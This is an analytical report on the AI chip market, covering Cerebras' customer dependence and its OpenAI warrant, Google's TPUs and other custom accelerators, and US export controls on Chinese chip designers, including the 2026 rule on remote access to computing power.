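Cerebras delivered its first systems in 2020, mostly to research laboratories and drug companies, and struggled to find a larger market. In November 2021, the Abu Dhabi Growth Fund jointly led a $250 million funding round that valued Cerebras at over $4 billion. In July 2023, the Abu Dhabi company G42 agreed to pay around $100 million for the first of up to nine supercomputers. Cerebras' revenue more than tripled that year, to $78.7 million, and reached $290.3 million in 2024.

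G42 also financed the company by paying in advance. Cerebras' operations brought in $452 million in cash in 2024, despite an operating loss of $101 million. Advance payments from G42 probably explain most of the difference. The $452 million was nearly twice what the 2021 round had raised, and Cerebras issued no shares for it. In return, it relied on one foreign buyer for most of its sales.

### The CFIUS review

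Cerebras first filed to go public in September 2024, and the filing revealed how much it depended on G42. About a week later, news emerged that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) was reviewing G42's investment in Cerebras. CFIUS is a group of government departments, led by the Treasury, that checks foreign investments in American companies for risks to national security. It can approve an investment, impose conditions or refer the case to the president, who can block it.

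CFIUS can review any purchase that would give a foreign investor control of an American company. For companies with sensitive technology, it can also review smaller stakes that come with a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a say in important decisions. Its proceedings are confidential, so the exact questions it asked about G42 aren't public. But G42 had worked with Chinese technology companies, including Huawei, and US officials had worried that it could pass American technology on to China.

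Cerebras' chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said in May 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the company to sell shares to G42, but Cerebras didn't list for another year. It raised $1.1 billion privately in September 2025, at a valuation of $8.1 billion, and withdrew its filing the next month without having set terms for the offering, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026). It filed again in April 2026. The CFIUS review can therefore account for at most eight of the nearly 20 months between the first filing and the listing.

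G42 later bought 3.5 million shares through two warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a set price. It paid one cent per share, about $35,000 in total. The shares were worth $650 million at the listing price. They carry no votes, which limits the kind of influence that concerns CFIUS.

### The OpenAI agreement and the listing

In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity from Cerebras. Data centre operators often measure capacity by the electricity it uses. Cerebras will deliver it in stages from 2026 to 2028, and OpenAI will pay for each stage for three or four years. OpenAI can also buy another 1,250 megawatts by the end of 2030. Patel and Singh give the deal's value as over $10 billion, the figure announced in January 2026, but Cerebras' prospectus from May puts it at more than $20 billion.

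With this contract, Cerebras was worth far more to investors. In April, Renaissance Capital estimated that the listing would raise up to $2 billion. In May, Cerebras sold its shares on the Nasdaq at $185 each and raised $6.4 billion, the largest stock market debut by a semiconductor company, according to GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter*. The price valued the company at about $41 billion, five times its valuation eight months earlier and about 80 times its 2025 revenue of $510 million.

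Cerebras reported a $237.8 million profit for 2025, but this came from a $363.3 million accounting gain on a forward contract (an agreement to exchange something later on set terms). Its operations lost $145.9 million. Investors were evidently paying for expected sales, most of them to OpenAI.

### How a warrant makes a customer a part-owner

OpenAI received a warrant as part of the agreement. It works in four steps:

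1. **Cerebras grants the right.** OpenAI may buy up to 33,445,026 new shares at $0.00001 each, so all of them together would cost it $334.
2. **The right takes effect in stages.** OpenAI could buy the first 13% of the shares once it had lent Cerebras $1 billion, in January 2026. It can buy another 17% when Cerebras' average market value over 30 days exceeds $40 billion, or earlier if OpenAI has made certain payments. The remaining 70% depends on deliveries of computing capacity, and OpenAI gets all of it only if it buys the full 2,000 megawatts.
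3. **OpenAI pays and Cerebras issues the shares.** This reduces every other owner's percentage of the company. If OpenAI bought all the shares in the warrant, it would own about 13% of Cerebras, before counting employees' stock options.
4. **OpenAI keeps or sells the shares.** They have no votes while OpenAI holds them, but normally turn into ordinary shares with one vote each when it sells them.

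The warrant is in effect a bulk discount that Cerebras' other shareholders pay for. At the listing price, the 33.4 million shares were worth $6.2 billion. If the optional capacity costs as much per megawatt as the first 750 megawatts, OpenAI would spend about $53 billion in total, and the discount would be 12%. The discount grows if the share price rises, so OpenAI also benefits from the success its orders bring Cerebras.

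These discounts already reduce Cerebras' reported sales, because accounting rules require it to deduct the value of customers' warrants from revenue. The deduction in the third quarter of 2026 was $36.4 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). That was about 15% of what Cerebras charged customers, and it left revenue of $210.8 million.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also has a warrant, but on less generous terms. It can buy 2.7 million shares at $100 each if it buys far more equipment than it has committed to lease. MarketBeat (2026) reports that by June the two companies had signed a final agreement to put Cerebras systems in AWS data centres.

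### OpenAI's influence

OpenAI's shares in Cerebras carry no votes. The shareholders from before the listing kept shares with 20 votes each, which gave them 99.2% of the votes. OpenAI's influence comes mainly from its contract, which restricts Cerebras from selling certain products and services to some of OpenAI's competitors. Cerebras warns that such terms may keep it from doing business with leading AI companies. If those companies can't buy from Cerebras, its presence in the market hardly reduces their dependence on Nvidia.

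The loan gives OpenAI further power over Cerebras. Cerebras owes 6% interest on it, except on any part it repays with computing capacity or equipment. OpenAI can demand early repayment if the agreement ends, and it can take control of the account holding the money if certain problems arise. It can also cancel some or all of its purchases if Cerebras delivers late or its service is too unreliable. The companies have agreed to design future models and hardware together, which could make Cerebras' chips better for OpenAI but not necessarily for anyone else.

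OpenAI's part-ownership gives it some reason to want Cerebras to prosper, but its interests as a customer are stronger. Each dollar OpenAI negotiates off the price saves it a dollar as a buyer and costs it at most about 13 cents as an owner.

Cerebras is still far more independent than Groq's chip business, which now operates inside Nvidia. Cerebras decides what to design and can sell to anyone its contracts don't exclude. An agreement with Microsoft helped raise Cerebras's share price by 17% in November 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*).

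### Dependence on a few customers

At first sight, Cerebras became much less dependent on G42 between 2024 and 2025:

| Customer | 2024 revenue | 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 85% ($247 million) | 24% ($122 million) |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) | not listed separately | 62% ($316 million) |
| All others | 15% ($44 million) | 14% ($71 million) |

But MBZUAI is also in Abu Dhabi, and it and G42 are related parties under accounting rules. Together they supplied 86% of revenue in 2025, slightly more than G42 alone supplied the year before. Sales to everyone else grew by about $28 million, an eighth of Cerebras' total revenue growth. At the end of 2025, MBZUAI also accounted for 78% of the money customers owed Cerebras.

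OpenAI will probably replace Abu Dhabi as the dominant customer. If it pays $20 billion for capacity it uses for three or four years, it will pay $5 billion to $7 billion a year once all 750 megawatts are running. Even if Cerebras' sales to other customers doubled from their 2025 total of $510 million, OpenAI would supply more than 80% of revenue.

The change already shows in Cerebras's revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from cloud and other services, which include capacity for OpenAI, rose 265% from a year earlier to $141.9 million. Hardware revenue, which had come largely from Abu Dhabi, fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million.

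Sales to Microsoft and AWS could make Cerebras less dependent on OpenAI. Feldman said revenue from Microsoft could begin in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). But these customers would have to spend billions of dollars a year to make much difference. Cerebras expects core revenue, its own adjusted measure, of only $940 million to $960 million for 2026.

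### Dependence on TSMC

Cerebras avoids the shortages of HBM and CoWoS packaging, but it depends on TSMC for all of its wafers. The two companies developed the manufacturing process together, and moving to another foundry would mean developing a new process. Cerebras has no long-term supply agreement with TSMC and buys through individual orders. It warns that TSMC could cut deliveries at short notice or raise prices, and that larger customers could persuade suppliers to give them Cerebras's share of capacity.

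Cerebras is also a small customer for TSMC. One of its earlier supercomputers uses 16 wafers and draws about 500 kilowatts, or 31 kilowatts per wafer. At that rate, computers drawing 750 megawatts would need about 24,000 wafers, or fewer than 700 a month over three years. At the end of 2025, TSMC could package about 70,000 wafers a month with CoWoS alone. TSMC can easily fit in an order of Cerebras' size, but it could also readily delay one in favour of Nvidia or Apple.

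A delay at TSMC would be especially damaging because Cerebras has promised OpenAI capacity by fixed dates. An earthquake in Taiwan, for example, might release a supplier from its obligations without releasing Cerebras from its own. In August, Cerebras (2026) announced that it would increase its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold that year and had contracts for 600 megawatts of data centre space. Those 600 megawatts are less than it has promised OpenAI alone by 2028.

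### Overseeing where the chips go

CFIUS formally reviewed G42's investment, but because G42 was also the main buyer of Cerebras' chips, the review gave US officials another way to oversee where those chips went. It also gave them considerable leverage, since the company could hardly go public while the government was still deciding whether Cerebras' largest customer could invest.

CFIUS can review a foreign customer's investment in a chip company but not its purchases of machines, even purchases as large as MBZUAI's in 2025. US export licences control sales more directly. Since October 2023, Cerebras has needed a licence to ship its systems to the United Arab Emirates. It has licences to supply G42 and MBZUAI, on condition that both seller and buyer take strict security measures against diversion and misuse. The government can revoke the licences if either side breaks the conditions, even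 after Cerebras has built the machines.

Neither control fits Cerebras' cloud business well, although cloud and other services now bring in two-thirds of its revenue. The machines it rents out stay in data centres, so far mainly in the United States and Canada, where officials can locate them fairly easily. But a foreign customer can use them remotely without importing a chip or buying a share. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers train certain large models. The proposal hadn't taken effect when Cerebras went public more than two years later.

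## Google's TPU and other chips designed by their buyers

Google and Amazon, Nvidia's most successful competitors so far, are also among its largest customers. Nvidia supplied about 65% of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's chips made up two-thirds of the rest. Both companies reached this share mostly by designing chips for their own data centres. Google began selling complete TPU systems to other companies on a large scale only in 2026, and Amazon plans to follow in 2027.

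### How the TPU multiplies

The main part of a TPU is its matrix unit, a grid of simple cells that each multiply and add. The chip loads the model's weights into the grid once, and they stay there while the input data streams past. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* explains this principle, which OpenAI's new chip also uses.

A very small layer of a neural network, with two inputs and two outputs, might have these weights:

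| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input A | 2 | 3 |
| Input B | 4 | 1 |

If A is 5 and B is 6, output 1 is 5 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 34 and output 2 is 5 × 3 + 6 × 1 = 21. A matrix unit for this layer has four cells, arranged like the table, with one weight in each. Inputs move to the right by one cell at each step, and running totals move down:

1. The 5 enters the cell with weight 2, which passes the product, 10, to the cell below.
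2. The 6 enters that lower cell, which has weight 4. The cell adds 24 to the 10 and puts out 34. Meanwhile the 5 has moved right to weight 3, and that cell passes 15 down.
3. The 6 moves right to weight 1. That cell adds 6 to the 15 and puts out 21.

The next pair of inputs can follow one step behind, so a busy unit completes a pair of outputs at every step. It reads each weight and input from memory only once and never stores the running totals there, which saves much of the energy spent fetching numbers from memory. The TPU's real matrix units have 256 rows and 256 columns, so each one takes in 256 new numbers and does 65,536 multiplications at every step.

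The drawback is that the grid has a fixed shape. A unit with n rows and n columns needs

steps = m + 2n − 2

to process m sets of inputs. For a single set, a 256-by-256 unit needs 511 steps, and each cell has something to do in only one of them. With 10,000 sets in a row, the cells are busy 95% of the time. A layer with only 100 inputs and 100 outputs would leave 85% of the cells empty however much data came through. Software can hide some of this waste by lining up the next job early, but the chip is still at its best with large, regular multiplications.

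Google can accept this because it knows what it will run. It uses TPUs to train its own models and serve its own products, so its engineers can shape a model to fit the grid, and they have to write the software only once. Google also owns Nvidia GPUs, which can run the work that doesn't fit. Graphcore had to sell its chip to customers whose models it couldn't choose.

The latest TPU in wide use, the seventh-generation Ironwood, has a peak speed of 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with about 5,000 trillion for Nvidia's Blackwell, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). The article also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that TPUs reach about 90% of their peak on language models, while GPUs reach 70 to 80%. At those rates, Ironwood would run language models slightly faster than Blackwell.

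A company that knows its own workload can still design a poor chip. Microsoft reportedly designed its first Maia chip more for image processing than for generative AI, and never used it for production AI services at scale. Its successor, Maia 200, came about six months late, partly because OpenAI asked for design changes. Tesla closed its Dojo chip project after years of work. Both companies lost money and time, but the failures didn't threaten their survival because they could keep buying from Nvidia.

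### Estimating Google's stock of TPUs

Epoch AI estimates that Google had a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or around 5 million H100-equivalents. TPUs made up almost 4 million of these, a little under four-fifths. The TPU share ranges from 76% to 82% across Epoch AI's range for the TPU total, assuming Google's other chips stay at about 1 million.

Epoch AI works out the number of TPUs from the accounts of Broadcom, Google's main supplier. Broadcom sold about $20 billion of AI chips in its 2025 financial year, and its executives' remarks imply that about $13 billion of this was for custom accelerators. Google probably paid about $12 billion of that. Epoch AI then estimates what each version of the TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

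price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs is about 60%, with a plausible range of 50 to 65%. Across that range, a chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 to $14,300, so $12 billion would buy between 840,000 and 1.2 million chips.

Memory may be another source of error. Epoch AI includes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the production cost, but *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to its customers. If that was already true in 2025, Google paid Broadcom less per chip than Epoch AI assumes, and the same revenue implies more TPUs.

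### What a buyer saves

Designing a chip is cheaper than buying one if

n > F ÷ (p − c)

Here n is the number of chips the company needs, F is the cost of the design, c is what it pays for each finished chip, and p is the price of the same computing power from Nvidia.

Epoch AI estimates that Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for each Ironwood chip, and that Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell product, costs $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU. At the middle of that range, and allowing for Ironwood's slightly lower peak speed, Google would have to pay Nvidia about $34,600 to replace one TPU, so it saves about $22,600 per chip before design costs. Even if the design costs $725 million, the high estimate for a leading-edge chip, Google recovers that after about 32,000 chips. At 10,000 chips, the design would add $72,500 to the cost of each one, and Google would do better to buy GPUs. At a million chips, it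 adds $725 to each, and Google saves about $22 billion overall.

That comparison probably overstates the TPU's price advantage. Nvidia's price covers part of a CPU and some server equipment, while the TPU price is for the chip module alone, and Google would get a discount from Nvidia on an order that large. Google also has to pay for power and buildings whichever chip it uses. Google claims that Ironwood's total cost is about 44% below that of a GB200 server, a much smaller gap than that between the chip prices.

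Google still pays Broadcom a margin of roughly $7,000 on each $12,000 Ironwood chip, which costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make. Amazon keeps more of the saving because it bought its own chip designer, Annapurna Labs, in 2015. SemiAnalysis estimates that each Trainium2 chip costs Amazon about $4,000. At that cost, the 1.4 million that Amazon had deployed by early 2026 cost about $5.6 billion. Buying the same computing power, equal to about 930,000 H100s, in the form of Nvidia B300s would cost about $16 billion.

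In theory, a startup that paid no margin to Broadcom could match Google's total cost per chip. If it could make a chip like Ironwood for $5,000 and also spent $725 million on the design, it would do so after selling about 94,000 chips. But Graphcore's sales in 2022 were worth about 330 chips. Google knows before it starts a design that it will use hundreds of thousands of chips. A startup has to spend the money first and then look for buyers, and the companies that could buy enough to make its chip cheap can also design their own.

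### Broadcom's part in the work

Google designs the overall architecture of the TPU. Broadcom turns it into a physical layout, orders the chips from TSMC and handles the supply chain. Broadcom has done this since 2014, and the Taiwanese company MediaTek now does some of the work. Broadcom's other customers include Meta, OpenAI, ByteDance and Fujitsu.

Broadcom (2026) reported $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue for the quarter that ended on 2 August, more than three times as much as a year before. According to Millward, custom accelerators made up 73% of it, or about $12.2 billion. That is nearly as much as Broadcom earned from custom accelerators in the whole of its 2025 financial year. Most of the rest came from networking chips. Broadcom expected AI chip revenue of $21.7 billion for the following quarter, about a fifth of what Nvidia's data centre business took in over roughly the same months.

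OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, around its own language models, while Broadcom did the physical implementation and networking, and the manufacturer Celestica builds the boards and racks (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says the project went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, instead of the usual 18 to 36, partly because its AI models helped with the engineering. But OpenAI and Broadcom had already been working together for more than 18 months when they announced their partnership in October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so the nine months probably exclude a good deal of preparation.

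Jalapeño is for inference only. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says it can run leading models at half the cost of a GPU and outperforms Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But Tan is selling the chip, and the comparison uses OpenAI's own workloads, which it was designed for. TechInsights considers its software immature. OpenAI is using its coding models to write and tune the chip's basic routines and to adapt other developers' models to run on it. If this works well, it would also weaken the software advantage that protected Nvidia from Graphcore, and other chip designers could use coding models in the same way.

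OpenAI and Broadcom plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators by the end of 2029, but they have barely started. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027, and that a second version of the chip was already well into development.

Meta has gone further with its own chip, MTIA, and has installed hundreds of thousands of them for inference on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 it announced four more versions for use by the end of 2027, about one every six months. A month earlier, it had agreed to buy millions of chips from Nvidia. Meta says MTIA doesn't replace GPUs, which it still needs to train its most advanced models.

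### TPUs for sale

Until recently, most outside customers could only rent TPUs through Google's cloud. In July 2026, Google's executives said the chips were becoming a hardware business too (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). TPUs now run in Meta's own data centres, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*). In October, Oracle said it would offer them in its cloud from 2027, and The Information reported that OpenAI planned to buy some.

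Google also uses its credit to secure data centre space for its chips. By July it had promised to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it doesn't own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) calls this the way Google sells TPUs. A landlord or lender may not trust a young cloud company to pay rent for many years, but will trust Google to pay if the tenant can't. The guarantee costs Google little unless tenants default. No startup could offer a similar one, because $44 billion is more than two and a half times what venture investors put into all AI chip companies in 2025.

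Anthropic is the largest outside customer for TPUs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the company's stock market filing that about $400 billion of its computing commitments, or half the total, is tied to TPUs. The amount clearly committed to TPUs is much smaller, at $161.2 billion for five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom. Another $114.5 billion is for Google Cloud, but Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing how much of that is for TPUs. The remaining $125 billion or more is Anthropic's estimate of what it may spend between 2028 and 2031. The Broadcom leases alone are worth about eight times as much as Cerebras' agreement with OpenAI.

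Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems in 2027 for about $84 billion, at a gross margin of 30%, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. At that margin, a system that costs $100 to make would sell for about $143, compared with about $400 at Nvidia's margin of about 75%. Google can afford the low margin because its own use of TPUs already justifies designing them, so an outside sale only has to cover the cost of the extra chips.

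Amazon is moving in the same direction. Its chip business, which also includes general-purpose processors, passed $25 billion in annualised revenue by mid-2026 (Chen, 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*). Amazon has since confirmed that it will sell Trainium3 to other companies' data centres in 2027. In tests described in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026), Trainium3 delivered more inference per dollar than Nvidia's GB300. Amazon also announced a version built around on-chip memory (SRAM) for fast responses, the speciality of Groq and Cerebras.

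Trainium4 seems to be running late. Amazon first promised it for late 2026 or early 2027 and now plans to release it in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026). While developing its own chips, Amazon is also still buying GPUs. It says it has the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and will add 2 million more over two years (Haranas, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, 2026).

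### Many designs from one foundry

Custom chips are making chip design less concentrated. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026, with their shipments growing by 44.6% that year and shipments of GPU servers by 16.1%. If the market has only these two kinds of server, the custom share was about 23.6% in 2025 and would rise by about four percentage points in 2026.

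Customers also gain bargaining power. OpenAI began renting TPUs in 2025, and a new deal with Nvidia soon followed. In August 2026, according to Parekh, Nvidia promised over $100 billion of credit support for a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI will fill entirely with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia might have done this anyway, but a customer with no other supplier would have been in a much weaker position to get such terms.

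Behind the designers, much less has changed:

| Chip | Design partners | Foundry and process | HBM per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | Broadcom, MediaTek | TSMC, 3 nm | 192 GB |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Marvell, Alchip | TSMC, 3 nm | 144 GB |
| Meta MTIA 400 | Broadcom | TSMC, reportedly 3 nm | 288 GB |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Marvell | TSMC, 3 nm | 216 GB |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Broadcom | TSMC, 3 nm | not listed |

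Jalapeño also uses HBM, so all of these chips need memory from the same three makers, and nearly all need TSMC's CoWoS packaging or a close variant to attach it. A company that replaces Nvidia GPUs with its own chips still competes for the same supplies. It is better protected against a design fault or a price rise at Nvidia, but not against an earthquake in Taiwan or a memory shortage. Tan told analysts that the memory shortage could delay customers' deployment of Broadcom's chips. Tesla's planned AI6 chip is an exception on manufacturing, because Samsung will make it under a $16.5 billion contract.

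Companies that design their own AI chips also share partners. Broadcom and Marvell have about 95% of the market for helping other companies design custom AI chips. Broadcom had about 15% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2026, more than AMD's 11%. If TSMC cut Broadcom's allocation, Google, Meta and OpenAI would probably all get fewer chips, even though they appear to be separate competitors to Nvidia.

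Ownership of AI computing power has hardly spread either. The five hyperscalers owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, and two of them, Meta and Oracle, are among the first outside buyers of TPUs. Microsoft, another hyperscaler, is expected to buy 40% of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips, according to The Decoder.

Anthropic's leases through Broadcom could change this somewhat. Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, and in June it completed the first $35 billion for Anthropic. Tan expects both companies to eventually run their own data centres, as the hyperscalers do. They would then depend less on Google, Amazon and Microsoft for space and power.

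They would still depend on competitors for many of their chips, because Google and Amazon develop AI models too. Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking into a chip of its own. Such a chip would make Anthropic less dependent on Google, though probably not on TSMC.

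## Cambricon and Chinese chip designers under US export controls

Cambricon, a Beijing AI chip designer, went public in Shanghai in July 2020 at a value of about $3.3 billion, the largest exit in Burke's table of AI chip companies. A month later, the GPU designer Biren raised $230 million. Both companies relied on TSMC to make their most advanced chips, and US export controls soon cut off that access. But Cambricon was worth 586.2 billion yuan, or about $88 billion, in October 2026, according to 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026). That is 27 times its value at listing and twice what Cerebras was worth when it went public.

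### Why Chinese designers could raise money cheaply

On the domestic stock market that Burke credited for Chinese startups' cheap funding, investors paid high prices relative to sales, so a company's owners could raise a lot of money and give up little of the company. At 59 times annual revenue, Cambricon could in theory have sold a tenth of itself for almost six years' worth of sales. At the end of 2020, Nvidia was worth 21.7 times its expected revenue and AMD 12.6 times. (Cambricon's multiple uses past revenue, which makes a growing company look more expensive, but the gap is still wide.)

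Cambricon listed on the STAR Market, a section of the Shanghai exchange that opened in 2019 and accepts technology companies before they make a profit. Such a market also helps private companies, because investors will pay more for shares they expect to sell in a few years. Bestechnic, which designs chips for voice recognition, listed there at $3.0 billion soon after Cambricon.

The Chinese state has also invested in the chip industry since 2014 through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which received new capital in 2019 and 2024. Much of the money went to factories, including those of SMIC, China's leading foundry. These investments did little for Cambricon or Biren in 2020, when TSMC could make better chips for them, but both later needed a Chinese foundry.

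### Cutting designers off from TSMC

The United States first restricted foundry access for a single company, the electronics maker Huawei. In May 2019, the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American products. Huawei could still order chips it had designed from TSMC, since those weren't American products. In 2020, the department extended the rule to foreign-made chips if the factory used American equipment or software. TSMC uses both, so it stopped supplying Huawei that September. The rule worked because the supply chain is concentrated. Three companies provide most chip design software, and every leading foundry needs American machines.

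In October 2022, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the same approach to all of China. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covers advanced chips, computers that contain them and some of the equipment for making them. TSMC needed a licence to make chips above certain limits for any Chinese designer. It reportedly suspended production for Biren that month while it checked whether Biren's new GPU exceeded the limits. The department added Cambricon to the Entity List in December 2022 and Biren in October 2023, which restricted their access to TSMC even for slower chips.

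### How the thresholds work

The main limit is on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

A chip usually has a different speed for each bit length, and its TPP is the highest product of speed and bit length. Groq (2024) lists its first chip at 750 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 188 trillion on 16-bit numbers. These speeds give products of 6,000 and 3,008, so the chip's TPP is 6,000. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 15,832.

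The 2022 rule required a licence for chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) notes that officials would normally refuse the licence. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had a TPP of 4,992 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could legally sell it in China.

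In October 2023, BIS dropped the condition about links. It also added a measure of performance density, as the Georgetown University research centre CSET explains:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's advanced circuitry, in square millimetres

Since then, a data centre chip has needed a full licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A second category of somewhat weaker chips can go to China after a faster procedure.

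| Chip | TPP | Area | Density | Full licence for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | Yes |
| Groq's first chip | 6,000 | 725 mm² | 8.3 | Yes |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | No |

Groq's chip exceeds both limits, although it came from a small company, used an old manufacturing process and had no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rule makes no exception for startups, and it probably hurts them more than it hurts Nvidia. Nvidia sold enough in China to justify designing a special version, but a startup with one chip would have had to pay for a second design to serve a market that might close again.

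The density limit prevents buyers from making up for weaker chips by using more of them. A designer could lower a chip's density by spreading the same circuitry over more silicon, but the chip would quickly become impractically large. A data centre chip with a TPP of 4,000 would escape both categories only if its density were below 1.6, which requires more than 2,500 square millimetres, about three times the area of the largest ordinary chips. Putting several small chips on one circuit board doesn't help either, because officials add up their performance.

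Neither measure accounted for memory. The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit the 2023 rule, reads its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. It could therefore generate text faster, despite having only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. Officials tightened the controls on the H20 in 2025.

### What foundries have to check

The layout file that a foundry receives doesn't show how fast the finished chip will be. According to CSET, foundries have no technology for checking these files against the performance limits, so they mostly have to trust what customers tell them. The 2023 rule therefore requires a foundry to investigate further if a product will have more than 50 billion transistors and use HBM. A design like Groq's, with only on-chip memory (SRAM), wouldn't trigger this check, though the performance limits would still apply.

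In 2024, the analysis firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI accelerators and found a processor made by TSMC, which another Chinese designer had reportedly ordered. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which reversed the burden of proof. Foundries must now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data centre chip unless the designer has official approval or the foundry can show otherwise in certain permitted ways. The November 2026 rule narrowed those permitted ways further, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

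US export controls make it hard for a Chinese startup to have an established foundry make its chips, as Graphcore, Groq and Cerebras did. Its main alternative is SMIC, which can't buy EUV machines. SMIC can print fine patterns with older equipment, but this takes more steps and usually yields fewer working chips.

### Looser and tighter rules in 2025 and 2026

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

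That decision left companies uncertain about which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies may have used this uncertainty to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance stating that such sales had needed a licence all along, because the requirement for companies headquartered in China predated the abandoned rule.

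Meanwhile, the administration had relaxed the policy on direct sales. Since 15 January 2026, officials have considered licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of normally refusing them. The seller must have the chips tested in the United States, take precautions over who will use them, and certify that American customers have enough supply, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

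The Compute Law Blog puts the upper limits for this treatment at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 at which a licence becomes necessary. Blackwell chips, at roughly 40,000, are still well above the upper TPP limit. Officials now also consider memory bandwidth, the property that made the H20 so useful.

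### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent remote access to chips it couldn't buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

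A new rule took effect on 19 November. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes its purpose as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to:

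- about 300 Blackwell-generation GPUs
- about 758 H100s
- 2,000 of Groq's first chips, or 28 racks like the 72-chip system in ALCF's *System Overview*, from a US government computing centre

The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre's owner starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, this change of use needs a licence, even if the owner had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that data centres with such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to American companies there, because officials fear chips will be diverted through these countries.

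The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one, so it seems to allow a Chinese company to rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected operators. That would be a poor way to train a large model, but it could work for inference, where each request needs only a small group of chips. The rule will therefore probably restrict training more than inference.

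Losing access to overseas data centres could still hurt Chinese AI developers. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that one of them, Moonshot, expects to take a year or more between major models, twice as long as now, if it loses all access. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Moonshot would have reason to exaggerate if it hoped to get the rule changed.

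### Chinese designers after TSMC

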